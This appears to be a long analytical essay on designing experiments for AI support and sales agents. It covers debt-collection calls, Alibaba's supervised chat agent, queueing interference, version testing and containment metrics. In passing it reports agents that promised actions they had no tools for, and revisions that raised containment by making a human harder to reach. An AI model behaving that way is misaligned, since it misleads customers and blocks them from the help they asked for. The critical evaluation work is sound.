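The second comparison is a randomised experiment on debts above 300 yuan. Each month the lender drew a random 10% of the newly overdue ones and split them in half. People made all the calls for one half. AI callers handled the other half for the first five days, and people took over on day 6. For every 100 yuan overdue, the half that began with the AI had repaid less by:

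- 12 yuan on day 5
- 2 yuan on day 10
- 0.8 yuan on day 30

Switching from AI to human callers closed most of the gap within days. The remaining 0.8 yuan, which Choi and colleagues round to 1%, hardly shrank over the next eleven months. Borrowers the AI had called were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next twelve monthly payments.

This direct evidence suggests that handing customers to staff after a bad start with an AI may recover most of the immediate loss but still leave them a little less cooperative for a year. Borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced person, or at a weekend, caught up within a few days, so Choi and colleagues suspect that contact with an AI does a particular kind of harm. The comparison is suggestive, but five days of AI calls may simply be a bigger setback than one poor call from a beginner.

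Choi and colleagues looked for the cause in the first call each borrower answered. Conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter than those with human callers. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers who promised an AI they would pay were also less likely to do so than those who promised a human. People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine, or less ashamed to break it. Human callers also rang each borrower nearly one more time a day than the AI did, which contributed to the overall gap.

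The lender upgraded its AI five times during the study and ran old and new versions side by side on randomly assigned cases. The most important improvement, between August and October 2021, raised the amount collected through day 5 by 3 percentage points. On day 6, however, the human callers who took over collected 3 points less, because the better AI had already reached the borrowers who were easiest to persuade. The total was about the same, so measuring only through day 5 would have made the upgrade look like a clear gain.

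Choi and colleagues found that the AI caller was less cost-effective than people even after subtracting staff salaries, except on smaller debts, where the two were equally cost-effective. Their calculation leaves out recruitment and training costs, which would favour the AI, and software development costs, which would favour people.

*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised experiments with a loan collection firm that had a very different result. AI callers that did not say they were AI collected 49 to 94% more than human callers when the AI was instructed to be friendly to borrowers who were slightly late and stern to those who were repeatedly late. When the instructions on which emotion to show did not suit the borrower, the AI did worse than people because it followed them anyway.

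A relative gain of 49% can be smaller than the lender's gap of 12 points, which is an absolute difference. If human staff collected 20% of what was overdue, a 49% improvement would raise that to about 30%, a gain of ten points.

The paper's explanation should carry over to support work. If a service tells everybody to sound upbeat, a staff member will probably drop the tone when a customer mentions a funeral, but an AI that follows its instructions exactly will not. Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the voice agent's success in hiring to consistency, since dozens of recruiters each interview in their own way and the AI removes much of that variation. The same consistency exposes every customer in the agent arm to a bad instruction. An experiment with one set of instructions therefore tests the instructions as much as the AI, and a company that rewrites them can't assume that the old result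 still holds.

### When customers know it is an AI

Choi and colleagues also summarise an earlier sales experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019). An AI caller offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal and did as well as proficient human salespeople. When it began the call by saying it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

This makes disclosure a confounder, a second difference between the arms that could by itself explain the gap in results. Suppose people sell to 10% of the customers they call and an undisclosed AI does the same. If disclosure cuts the AI's rate by 80%, the AI sells to 2%. A company that tested only people against a disclosed AI would find the AI eight percentage points behind and might spend months improving its sales technique, even though the disclosure at the start of the call caused the whole gap.

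A third arm with an undisclosed AI separates the two effects. The difference between the disclosed and undisclosed AI is the effect of disclosure, and the difference between the undisclosed AI and human staff is the effect of everything else about the call. But hiding the AI from customers for an experiment is hard to defend and may be illegal in some places. It also usually isn't necessary for deciding the agent's share of requests, because that decision depends on how customers respond to the agent they will meet. The service should therefore test the agent with the introduction it plans to use at full release.

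The 80% figure is a poor guide to agents today. The sales experiment is at least seven years old, and many people have since become used to talking to AI systems. At PSG, the voice agent identified itself immediately, yet only 5% of interviews ended because the applicant refused to continue, and applicants rated the firm about the same in both arms. Job applicants also have a reason to stay on the line, while somebody who receives a sales call loses nothing by hanging up. A customer with a missing parcel has a reason to stay too, at least until the agent fails to help, and so is probably closer to the job applicant.

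### Why the results differ

The task explains part of the pattern. An applicant wants the interview to go well and the interviewer can follow a guide, whereas a debt collector has to persuade somebody to do something unpleasant. Most support requests are like the interview, since the customer wants the problem solved. Refusing a refund or talking a customer out of cancelling is more like collecting a debt, so a service could reasonably keep those requests with staff at first.

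But the task can't be the whole explanation, because AI callers beat people in one set of debt collection experiments and lost to them in the other. The technology may matter more. The lender's callers date from around 2021, and their upgrades mainly improved how well they recognised and understood speech. PSG's voice agent used a large language model, which can respond to what an applicant has just said. The lender's results are therefore weak evidence about how well a current agent can hold a conversation. They would still be relevant if the AI callers did worse because people don't feel bound by promises to a machine, since better conversation might not change that. Repeating the lender's experiment with a current voice agent, and telling people in one arm but not another that the caller is an AI, would help to tell these explanations apart.

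The experiments also differ in whether people reviewed the AI's work before it took effect. In both hiring studies, people read what the AI had gathered and could discount it, so a clumsy interview did limited harm. This arrangement is close to approval mode. On the debt calls, whatever the AI said took effect at once. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none establishing that an AI can safely make the final hiring decision. Chicago Booth reports that Jabarian considers current voice AI best suited to structured roles with many applicants.

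An AI support agent that pays refunds without approval is more like the AI that called debtors than the one that interviewed job applicants. The hiring results are good evidence that an AI can ask questions and record the answers as well as staff do, but poor evidence that it can be trusted to pay refunds.

### Rare errors, later effects and larger shares

Even the largest of these experiments is a poor test for serious errors, because offers, job starts and retention would not reveal them. The experiment was large enough for rare errors to occur. If the voice agent misstated the salary in one interview in 10,000, it would have done so about four times in the AI arm, but only reading the transcripts could have revealed those mistakes.

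The hiring experiment came closest to measuring harm with a survey question about discrimination. In the AI arm, 3.3% of respondents felt that the interviewer had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 6.0% in the human arm. This is encouraging, but only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, so the respondents in the two arms may differ even though applicants were assigned at random.

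Short experiments can also miss long-run effects. The lender found the small lasting shortfall only because it followed its borrowers for a year. On day 10 the gap was 2 points and closing fast, so a company that stopped there might have expected it to disappear. The hiring results extend to four months of employment. These results don't cover what happens after customers or applicants have dealt with an AI many times. For example, applicants might learn which answers produce a good transcript and coach one another, which would shrink the AI's advantage.

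The size of the AI's share is less of a limitation in hiring, because the voice agent was the interviewer for about 75% of eligible applications at PSG, including those from applicants who chose it. But human recruiters still reviewed every application, so the experiment provides no evidence about a firm that has laid off most of its recruiters.

A gain measured between two arms can also disappear when everyone moves to the better one. PSG steadily needed staff and made offers to any applicant above a quality bar, so an extra offer in the AI arm took little away from the human arm. If a firm had only ten vacancies and AI interviews made applicants look stronger, offers would shift from the human arm to the AI arm, and the experiment would show a large advantage for AI. After a full switch to AI interviews, the firm would still make ten offers. Any advantage from speed could fade in a similar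 way if rival recruiters also began interviewing applicants within minutes.

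## How the split affects the staff who handle the rest: Alibaba's experiment

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned its customer service staff, rather than its customers, to work with or without an AI agent. This made it possible to measure how an agent affects the requests it doesn't handle, which the hiring and debt collection experiments could not do. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the results, which are the closest published evidence on a support service that splits requests between an AI agent and people.

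### Who did what

The staff were freelancers on piece rates who worked remotely for Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba put 302 of them in the treatment group and 345 in the control group. In the first two weeks of August, all of them handled their own chats. From 15 to 31 August, the AI agent started every eligible chat that reached a treated worker. Eligible chats involved standard problems, and more than half were about payments. The worker could watch on a separate screen and take over at any time, and two algorithms escalated chats automatically. Treated workers still handled ineligible chats themselves, while control workers handled both kinds.

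The study covered 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were eligible. The agent started about 11,500, or 1.7% of the total. Alibaba labelled chats as eligible or ineligible in both groups, so the researchers could compare the same type of chat across groups. They measured how each treated worker's results changed between the two periods and subtracted the change among control workers.

| Change due to the agent | Eligible chats | Ineligible chats | All chats |
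|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

Customers with eligible chats were clearly less satisfied, but the average rating over all chats didn't fall, because there were 16 ineligible chats for every eligible one. If the effects on eligible and ineligible chats' ratings stayed the same size, they would cancel out when about 18% of chats were eligible. But the effects would probably change, since giving the agent a larger share of chats also changes the staff's workload.

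The 3.2% refers to the time from the start of a chat to its end, so it is also not a saving in labour. Staff typically had three chats open at once, and an average chat lasted 462 seconds, of which the worker actively spent 248 on it.

### What happened in the chats the agent started

The researchers then divided 11,069 of the agent's chats by how they ended and paired each with a similar chat that a control worker had handled from start to finish.

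| How the chat ended | Share | Duration, as reported | Duration, converted | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated it for a technical reason | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Algorithm escalated it because of the customer's emotions | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.93 | +6.0 points |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
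| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.86 | no clear change |

The converted column corrects an error in the paper's percentages, which are taken directly from an analysis of the logarithm of duration. Coefficients from such an analysis approximate percentage changes only when the changes are small. A coefficient of −0.646 means chats lasted e^(−0.646) = 0.52 times as long, so they were 48% shorter. The same correction changes the reduction for all eligible chats from 16.8% to 15.5%.

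Technical escalations took longer but otherwise went well. When a customer asked for something the agent couldn't do, a person took over, and the customer was about as satisfied as if a person had answered from the start. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure, and the paper concentrates on them, but they were few. If we weight each group's change in rating by its size, about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings comes from chats that the agent finished without escalation, where better handovers would not help.

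These customers came back no more often than those in the matched chats, so the researchers suspect that the agent's style of communication displeased them. That is plausible, but knowing they were talking to an AI could also have led customers to give lower ratings, and the researchers don't report whether customers knew.

The paper attributes the result for emotional escalations to timing. The averages imply that the agent and customer had exchanged about seven rounds of messages before an emotional escalation, compared with three or four before the other kinds. By then the customer was angry, and the worker put in less effort. Staff sent 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, compared with 10.0 after a technical one, and were proactive, for example by offering to follow up, in 44% of chats compared with 58%. The researchers call this learned helplessness, in which people stop trying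 when they expect to fail.

The drop in effort is fairly small, though, and could have other causes. After seven rounds, the agent may already have asked most of the useful questions. The paper also treats staff's smaller share of the rounds in these chats (43%, against 65% after technical escalations) as a sign of low effort, but staff who take over late will have a smaller share even if they try just as hard.

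### How far to trust the results

Random assignment supports the comparisons in the first table but not those in the second, because Alibaba randomised workers, and the escalation groups formed afterwards, depending on how each chat went. The researchers matched chats on the customer's history, the worker's record, the type of problem and the tone of the first message, but none of these shows whether a customer would become angry later.

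Suppose 10% of customers get angry because their request is refused, whether the agent or a person answers. They give a rating of 2 and everyone else gives 4, so the average is 3.8. The algorithm flags the angry 10% among the agent's chats. Their first messages look ordinary, so they are matched with a typical mix of control-group chats, which averages 3.8. The comparison then shows a fall of 1.8 points, although the agent did no worse than a person and the late takeover did no harm. Some of the fall of 0.93 could have come about this way.

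The same bias probably makes the result for the agent's solo chats more convincing. The agent's ratings were 0.86 lower even though that group excludes customers who visibly lost patience and the matched group includes people like them. For the unprompted takeovers, the bias could have skewed the result in either direction, because staff may have stepped in where they could see a solution or where the chat was already going wrong.

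A service could test the timing explanation directly by randomly giving half of the agent's chats a more sensitive alarm, then comparing the two halves across all their chats, including those that never escalated.

Customers rated only 17% of chats. The researchers found similar response rates among treated and control workers, but eligible chats are such a small part of the total that this check could easily miss a change among them. In the matched samples, customers rated 23% of chats in the emotional group and 16% in the group where the agent finished alone, perhaps because angry customers were keener to leave a rating.

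The change in repeat contacts for eligible chats was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 points fewer to 5.2 points more. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. Across all chats, 43% of customers came back about the same problem within a week, so a chat that "the agent resolved" often didn't settle the problem. I read this as a hint that the agent solved slightly fewer problems, and it certainly doesn't prove that the agent solved as many.

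Pay may also have influenced the results. According to the paper, workers could earn a bonus for good service on ineligible chats but were paid for eligible chats by volume alone. Treated workers therefore had a financial reason to concentrate on their own chats rather than the agent's. This could account for some of the improvement on ineligible chats, but it doesn't explain why workers put in less effort after emotional escalations than after technical ones.

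The agent dates from May 2024, and the experiment lasted 17 days. The day after the experiment ended, Alibaba gave the agent to all its staff, which removed the control group. There seems to be no later randomised test of the same arrangement. The closest is T-Tech's test of a newer system, in which evaluators found no significant loss of accuracy. Because accuracy is different from satisfaction, that result doesn't settle whether customers still give newer agents lower ratings.

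Winning back a frustrated customer may still be difficult after today's AI has been replaced. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a year-long experiment in which AI assisted 138 staff in more than 250,000 conversations. According to the Alibaba paper, that assistance made some chats faster and friendlier but worked poorly when staff had to recover from an earlier service failure.

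### How the agent changed chats it never touched

The agent took no part in ineligible chats, yet treated workers' ratings on those chats rose by 0.091 points, probably because the workers could give them more attention. Treated workers spent about six seconds less per chat looking at other conversations, out of an average of 213 seconds, and the chats became about eight seconds shorter.

This is interference, and it would bias an ordinary split in which the same staff supervise the agent and make up the human arm. Suppose that without an agent, staff would average 3.57 on a set of requests and the agent would average 3.16, so the true gap is 0.41. If the agent takes some of the load and the staff's average rises to 3.66, the measured gap is 0.50, which makes the agent look worse than it is. If the agent instead escalates so much that it overloads the staff, their average falls below 3.57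 and the measured gap is too small.

Alibaba avoided most of this interference by having a control group of workers with no agent. Repeat contacts could still have affected that group, since a customer the agent failed to help might come back and reach any worker. But a 2.3-percentage-point increase in repeat contacts across 11,500 chats is only about 265 extra contacts, spread over roughly 38,000 workers.

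Chat routing could have caused a larger problem. *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference* (2023) simulates servers that share incoming work, with each new job going to one of the shortest queues. When some servers are sped up, they get more jobs and the others get fewer. In a support service that routed chats this way, control workers would have less work because their colleagues had an agent. Alibaba's software assigned chats without regard to how quickly workers were finishing them, which should have prevented this.

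Queues matter more as the agent's share grows. In the simplest queue model, where one person serves everyone, the average wait is ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) times the average handling time, where ρ is the fraction of time that person is busy. The average wait is nine handling times when the person is busy 90% of the time, and 19 at 95%. An agent that adds a little work through escalations can therefore double the wait for customers who never used it. *Queue & AI* (2026) models the time people spend reviewing AI output and redoing bad work, and finds that the AI's share affects waits by changing the average time per task, how much that time varies, and how close staff are to full capacity.

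A small trial may not reveal any of this. In *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions*, Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues (2024) study programmes in which a limited number of people step in when someone needs help, such as a scheme in Kenya that contacts tuberculosis patients who stop confirming that they have taken their medicine. In their model, the benefit per patient stays steady as a trial grows, then shrinks once patients have to wait for help. Alibaba's supervisors could often step in early because the agent had so few chats. If the agent handled a third of all chats, escalated customers might have to queue, and the technical escalations that went well in 2024 could start to turn out like the emotional ones.

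### Why the remaining requests take longer

When an agent takes the easy requests, the staff's average handling time rises even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose the support service gets 4,000 easy requests a week that take five minutes each and 6,000 hard ones that take 15:

- Without the agent, staff spend 110,000 minutes on 10,000 requests, an average of 11 minutes.
- If the agent finishes half the easy ones, staff spend 100,000 minutes on 8,000 requests, an average of 12.5 minutes.
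- If it finishes all of them, staff spend 90,000 minutes on 6,000 requests, an average of 15 minutes.

In the last case, staff have 40% fewer requests but only 18% less work. A manager who cut staff by 40% would have 66,000 minutes of labour for 90,000 minutes of work. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders in which only 21% had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7%.

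Something similar may have happened at HMRC, the UK tax authority, although it moved simple queries to a website rather than to an AI agent. According to the BBC's *People face 23-minute wait for HMRC helplines*, HMRC advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the average call rose from just over 11 minutes to more than 13. The total time spent on calls fell only from 5 million hours to 4.7 million. If the loss of simple queries explains all of the increase in call length, the missing calls had lasted about three minutes each, which is plausible for a query such as checking a tax code. But the Jersey Evening Post notes that the National Audit Office, which published the figures, also considered falling efficiency as an explanation. Handling times for each type of call would help to distinguish the two explanations, so a support service should log them before its agent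 starts.

The change in mix can also reduce pay. In the example, staff who earn a fixed amount per request handle four requests an hour instead of 5.5, so their hourly pay falls by 27%. Alibaba's treated workers were better protected because the company also paid them for the chats they supervised.

The remaining customers may be angrier too. In *Angry callers, complex calls* (Isaacs, 2026), the labour researcher Sean O'Brady argues that AI leaves call-centre staff with mostly complicated calls and frustrated callers, and that more of them are taking stress leave. A South Korean union federation surveyed 168 call-centre workers, who put daily complaints at 8.55 before AI and 10.08 after it (Lee, 2026, *S. Korea*). That survey is small and relies on memory. Alibaba's experiment suggests the opposite for ineligible chats, but its AI agent took very few chats, and the researchers didn't measure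 how staff felt.

### Randomising teams or time periods

One remedy for interference is to randomise whole teams. Some teams get the agent and others don't, and each keeps its own queue, with no overflow between them. Because teams differ, the results are less precise. Suppose the service has 20 teams that each handle 500 requests a week, and outcomes within a team have a correlation of 0.01. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 499 × 0.01 ≈ 6, so 10,000 requests give only as much precision as about 1,670 independent ones.

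A compromise is to give teams different agent shares at random and then randomise the requests within each team. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) describes this as a randomised saturation design. With invented resolution rates, it might produce these results:

| Agent share of the team's eligible requests | Staff resolve | Agent resolves | Whole team |
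|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | – | 80% |
| 10% | 81% | 77% | 80.6% |
| 40% | 76% | 75% | 75.6% |

In the 40% teams, staff resolve a smaller share of requests than in the 0% teams, and the agent resolves a smaller share than in the 10% teams, presumably because escalations are overloading the staff. Comparing the agent only with staff in the same teams hides this, because the agent is just one point behind them and looks almost good enough. The 10% teams do slightly better than the 0% teams, as Alibaba's treated workers did on their ineligible chats.

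Few services have enough teams to do this well. Six teams can be divided into three at 0% and three at 40% in only 20 ways, so even if all three teams at 40% did worse than the other three, chance alone would produce that pattern one time in 20. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) develops tests based on reassigning the shares in this way, because the usual approximations can be unreliable with few groups at each share.

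A service with only one team can instead run a switchback experiment, in which the whole service uses the agent on some days and not on others, in random order. Everyone waiting at a given moment is then under the same arrangement. Ride-hailing and delivery companies often test changes this way. If the average wait varies from day to day with a standard deviation of two minutes, a service that runs 20 days of each kind has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.8 minutes. Detecting smaller differences would take months.

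One day can also affect the next. For example, a backlog from Monday, when the agent is on, can delay customers on Tuesday, when it is off. The service can leave the first hours of each day out of the analysis, but that doesn't help with repeat contacts, which arrive up to a week later. Switchbacks are therefore better for measuring waiting times than for measuring false resolutions. They also break sticky assignment, since a customer who returns on another day may get a different arrangement.

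Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, study a queue that customers join or avoid depending on its length and the price. Instead of only comparing high-price and low-price periods, they measure how a small price change affects the decision to join at each queue length, then use a model of the queue to calculate the effect on congestion. This usually gives a more precise estimate from the same data, and it also works if each customer gets a randomly chosen price. A support service could try the same method with small changes in the share of requests sent to AI agents, but it would have to adapt the model first, and a model that fits poorly could give a precise but wrong answer.

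### Dedicated or mixed supervisors

Workers in Alibaba's treatment group supervised the agent while handling their own chats. A worker busy with two difficult chats may not look at the agent's screen until the alarm goes off. A company could instead assign some staff only to supervise. The researchers expect dedicated supervisors to notice a frustrated customer sooner and to step in more willingly, which matters most where frustration is common or delay is expensive.

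However, people who only supervise may lose touch with ordinary customer problems and forget how to solve them. They would also deal with far more angry customers. At Alibaba's rates, someone who supervised 100 chats a day would get about nine emotional escalations a day, while someone with 100 chats a day in a mixed role would get one every two days. The researchers worry that this would exhaust supervisors, and if staff already try less hard with these customers, getting nine a day may reduce their effort further.

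The researchers also count the better results on ineligible chats as a benefit of mixed roles. That is less certain, because the experiment had no dedicated supervisors for comparison. Dedicated supervisors would also free other staff from eligible chats, so some of the improvement might remain, depending on how many people the service moved into supervision. Randomly assigning some teams to each arrangement would test this.

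For now, mixed roles seem safer when the agent's share is small and there is too little supervision to fill a day. A more sensitive alarm could make up for some of the divided attention. As the share grows, a service could rotate people through supervision so that nobody does it all week. In TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers*, Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester suggests small teams with a couple of staff, a manager and an AI specialist, in which beginners learn from experienced colleagues. Beginners will need an arrangement like this if the agent takes the easy requests that new staff used to practise on.

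## Comparing revised agent versions on live requests

Developers often revise a support agent to fix a fault, add a tool or switch to a newer model. Any revision can make the agent worse, so the service has to try it on live requests. A nested split allows this without sending more customers to an agent. Staff keep 95% of all requests, and the current and revised versions get 2.5% each. With 10,000 requests a week, staff handle 9,500 and each version handles 250.

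The service assigns customers in two random draws. The first puts 5% of customers in the agent arm, as before. The second uses a hash with a different salt to divide those customers between the two versions. If the service took the revised version's customers from the human arm instead, agents would serve more customers, and the service would be comparing customers who are new to the agent with customers who may have used it for weeks.

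### What 250 requests a week can reveal

Suppose the current version resolves 80% of its requests. The table applies the earlier sample-size formula, with a two-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

| Revised version resolves | Requests needed per version | Time at 250 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 2 days |
| 70% | 290 | 8 days |
| 75% | 1,090 | 4 weeks |
| 82% | 6,000 | 24 weeks |

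The nested split can reveal a badly broken version within days, but it can't confirm a small improvement soon enough to be useful. By week 24, the developers will probably have revised the agent several more times. Even if the agent received 20% of all requests, confirming a gain of two percentage points would take six weeks.

The service often doesn't need to confirm that a revision is better. If the revision fixes a known fault, showing that the new version is no more than five points worse overall may be enough. That takes about 1,000 requests per version, or four weeks, if the two versions are equally good.

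A service that needs a faster result could also give the revised version all 500 of the agent's weekly requests and compare it with the old version's past record. If that record is long enough to establish the 80% precisely, the test needs about 2,900 requests, or six weeks. The human arm makes this safer than an ordinary before-and-after comparison, because a harder mix of requests should lower the staff's results too. The human arm can't detect a change that affects only the agent, such as a new product that staff know about but the help pages don't cover.

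Cresta, which sells AI agents for contact centres, reports that a home security provider with 1,800 calls a week needed about 5,500 calls, or three weeks, to test a warmer voice. Another customer, a brand with 180 conversations a week, needed twelve weeks to test bullet points against prose. Cresta suggests that when volume is that low, teams often learn more from transcript review and simulation.

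In the third example, a lender wanted the agent to ask customers to give it one try before offering to transfer them to a person. Only 8% of the lender's conversations were relevant to that change. Cresta calculated that 190 of those would be enough, which the lender could collect in under a week. But with 95 conversations per version and a starting rate of 50%, the lender could reliably detect only a rise of about 20 percentage points, so a test that short would miss most realistic improvements.

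Restricting the test to relevant conversations is still worthwhile, because the other 92% dilute the effect. The service has to decide which conversations are relevant before the versions can behave differently. It could select conversations in which the customer asks for a person in the first message, but not those in which the agent offers a transfer, because the revision changes how often the agent makes that offer.

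### What counts as a new version

AWS's *Prompt, agent, and model lifecycle management* describes a support agent as a prompt, a set of tools, a knowledge base and a model that its provider may update. A change to any of the four can change how the agent behaves, so the service should then give the agent a new version number. In AWS's example, someone edits the prompt and accidentally deletes the instruction to escalate unresolved problems. Tickets then disappear, and nobody notices until users complain.

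AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* adds tool permissions and escalation thresholds to the list. It also describes a common mistake, treating prompt changes as low-risk because the code hasn't changed.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested the same model with two different prompts in five invented shopping scenarios. The model proposed a concrete next step in two scenarios with a general assistant's prompt and in all five with a sales prompt, but it clearly chose the right product in only three with either prompt. It also offered to do things it had no tools for, such as shipping a cable or holding a venue, in two scenarios with the general prompt and four with the sales prompt. Five scenarios are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show how a one-paragraph edit could lead an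 agent to make promises that staff have to keep.

The knowledge base is the hardest part to freeze. If both versions read the same live help pages, an edit during the test changes both of them. The comparison stays fair, but the winning version will differ slightly from the one that started the test, so the log should record the date of the help pages along with the version number.

### How the platforms divide the traffic

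In Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)*, a company saves each version of its agent as a read-only snapshot, then splits traffic between the versions by percentage, such as 90 and 10. The software can log which version handled each turn of a conversation. Google Cloud's sample analysis counts each version's tool calls and what they returned, so the company would quickly notice if one version paid refunds twice as often as the other.

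AWS announced a similar feature in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore introduces new optimization capabilities to continuously improve agents*. Companies first run a revision on a fixed set of test cases, then try it on live traffic. According to AWS's *A/B testing*, automatic evaluators score each session after it ends, and the software reports the difference between the versions with a p-value and a confidence interval. If the revision performs better, one command stops the test and prepares the new version for full release.

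AWS keeps each session on one version, but a returning customer normally starts a new session and may get the other version. Scores typically arrive within 15 minutes of a session ending, which is too early to know whether the customer will come back. A support service would therefore have to assign each customer to a version itself and add repeat contacts to the results later.

These platforms set percentages of the agent's traffic, not of all requests. AWS recommends starting a new version at 5 to 10%, or 25 to 50 requests a week in the nested split. At 25 a week, the service would need about two weeks to detect the fall from 80% to 60% that an even split detects in two days. An even split usually makes more sense when the agent's share is already small.

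AWS also says that users can check the results at any time without affecting their statistical validity. Checking alone does no harm, but the sample program in AWS's *Run an A/B test with target-based routing* checks every five minutes and stops as soon as the results are significant. With an ordinary p-value, stopping this way makes false positives more likely. A service should fix the number of requests in advance unless it knows that the p-values allow for continuous checking. The same page includes illustrative results that label a difference significant with 24 sessions in one arm and six in the other, but these numbers should not be used as a guide to sample size.

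AWS recommends rolling back to a version that the team has marked as known to be good, which may not be the previous one. If the team released version 7 on Monday and version 8 on Tuesday, a fault that appears on Tuesday afternoon could be in both, so the service should restore version 6.

### When containment rises for the wrong reason

A test also needs a measure of which version is better. Many companies use containment, the share of the agent's requests that end without a person taking over. Google Cloud, for example, describes a small first test as a way to make sure a new version doesn't lower containment. Containment is easy to count and closely related to cost. But it also rises when an agent makes it harder to reach a person, as it would have in AWS's example of the deleted escalation instruction.

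Cresta describes a team that gave its agent a warmer greeting and saw containment rise the next week. In the transcripts, some customers were redirected for two extra turns and then gave up on reaching a human. The lender's plan to have customers try the agent first could have the same effect.

Suppose a revised version asks one more question before it transfers anybody, and each version gets 1,000 requests. Staff solve 80% of the requests they take over:

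| | Current version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Agent finishes without a person (containment) | 700 (70%) | 780 (78%) |
| Of these, the problem is solved | 630 | 640 |
| Of these, false resolutions | 70 | 140 |
| Staff take over | 300 | 220 |
| Of these, the problem is solved | 240 | 176 |
| All problems solved | 870 (87%) | 816 (81.6%) |

Containment rises by eight points, but false resolutions double. The revised version keeps 80 more requests from staff but solves only ten of them. A cost measure would not reveal the problem either, because staff workload still falls. Even if half of the 70 additional customers with false resolutions come back, staff get 35 more contacts but 80 fewer transfers.

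At 250 requests a week per version, the rise in containment would probably be significant within two weeks, and a team that stopped at that first significant result would release the worse version. If those returning customers raised repeat contacts from 20% to 23.5% of requests, detecting the increase would take about 2,200 requests per version, or nearly nine weeks, plus a week for the last customers to return.

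Cresta's remedy is to pair the main measure with a guardrail metric, such as customer satisfaction, that must not worsen. Satisfaction alone would be slow to reveal a decline, because at Alibaba's response rate of 17% each version would receive only about 43 ratings a week. A faster guardrail is the share of customers who get a person, among those who ask for one. If 50 of each version's weekly customers ask, and that share falls from 95% to 75%, one week would probably be enough to detect the drop.

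Reviewers can also measure false resolutions directly by reading a random sample of the conversations that each version finished alone. In the example, false resolutions rise from 10% of those conversations to 18%. Detecting this increase takes about 300 transcripts from each version, which the reviewer with 25 hours a week can read in two weeks. The service should still track repeat contacts and count each one against the version that handled the first conversation.

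If the main measure were the share of all problems solved, whether the agent or staff solved them, the revised version would have done worse from the start. Containment could then serve as a secondary measure of cost.

### A sales study with four arms

A more elaborate design compares two AI models, human staff and no help at all. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Selling in the Wild*, reports a study of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. It ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. On the 20 sites that already had staff answering live chat, the software randomly assigned visitors to four arms and kept them there:

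- 10% got no agent.
- 30% got the site's own staff.
- 30% got Javo.
- 30% got an agent built on GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, in identical software.

Tannenbaum, the study's only author, is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo. He does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed, though an appendix is titled "Deviations from the Registered Plan". The study's design deserves more attention than its figures until someone independent repeats the study.

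The comparison between the two models is the strongest part of the study. Visitors who wrote to Javo were 21.6% more likely to order, book or become a qualified lead than those who wrote to the other agent (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.3%). Restricting a comparison to people who engage is usually risky, but the risk is smaller here because both agents had the same greeting and visitors sent their first message before either model had produced any text. Almost the same share of visitors wrote to each agent (8.07% and 8.06%).

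The revenue figures are harder to believe. Javo earned 10.0% more per visitor than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent, while the expected gain was 1 to 4%. These results imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent. The margins of error are wide enough that this could be chance, but it is strange for an agent with the same tools and sales instructions.

Tannenbaum again compares only visitors who engaged when comparing Javo with staff. Of those who engaged with Javo, 11.26% bought or enquired, compared with 11.20% of those who engaged with staff. This time the chat windows differed before the first message. Javo's greeting identified it as an AI, while the staff's window showed a person's first name. Only 5.80% of visitors in the human arm started a chat.

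At those rates, if each arm had 10,000 visitors, staff would chat with 580, of whom about 65 would buy, and Javo would chat with 807, of whom about 91 would buy, although Javo's 8.07% comes from all 100 sites. The 26 extra buyers may be people Javo persuaded, or people who would have bought without talking to anyone and asked a quick question only because the chat was with a machine. The nearly equal purchase rates among people who chatted fit both explanations.

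An analysis by assignment would avoid this. The plan called for one, and for an estimate of how much the difference in who engaged could have changed the result, but the results section includes neither.

The paper also gives two non-inferiority margins. Javo may sell up to 7% less than staff, in relative terms, according to the abstract, results and conclusion, and up to 10% less according to the methods. The confidence interval runs from 5% worse to 6% better, so Javo meets both margins. But readers can't tell which margin Tannenbaum set before seeing the results.

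The count of returned goods has a similar problem. It runs until 30 October, 30 days after the study ended, but the paper is dated 20 October. Only orders from the last ten days of the five-month study would have had less than 30 days for returns, so a full count would probably not change the reported rates much (4.0% with Javo and 4.1% with no agent). Tannenbaum's *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, dated 21 November, repeats the sales results without updating the returns.

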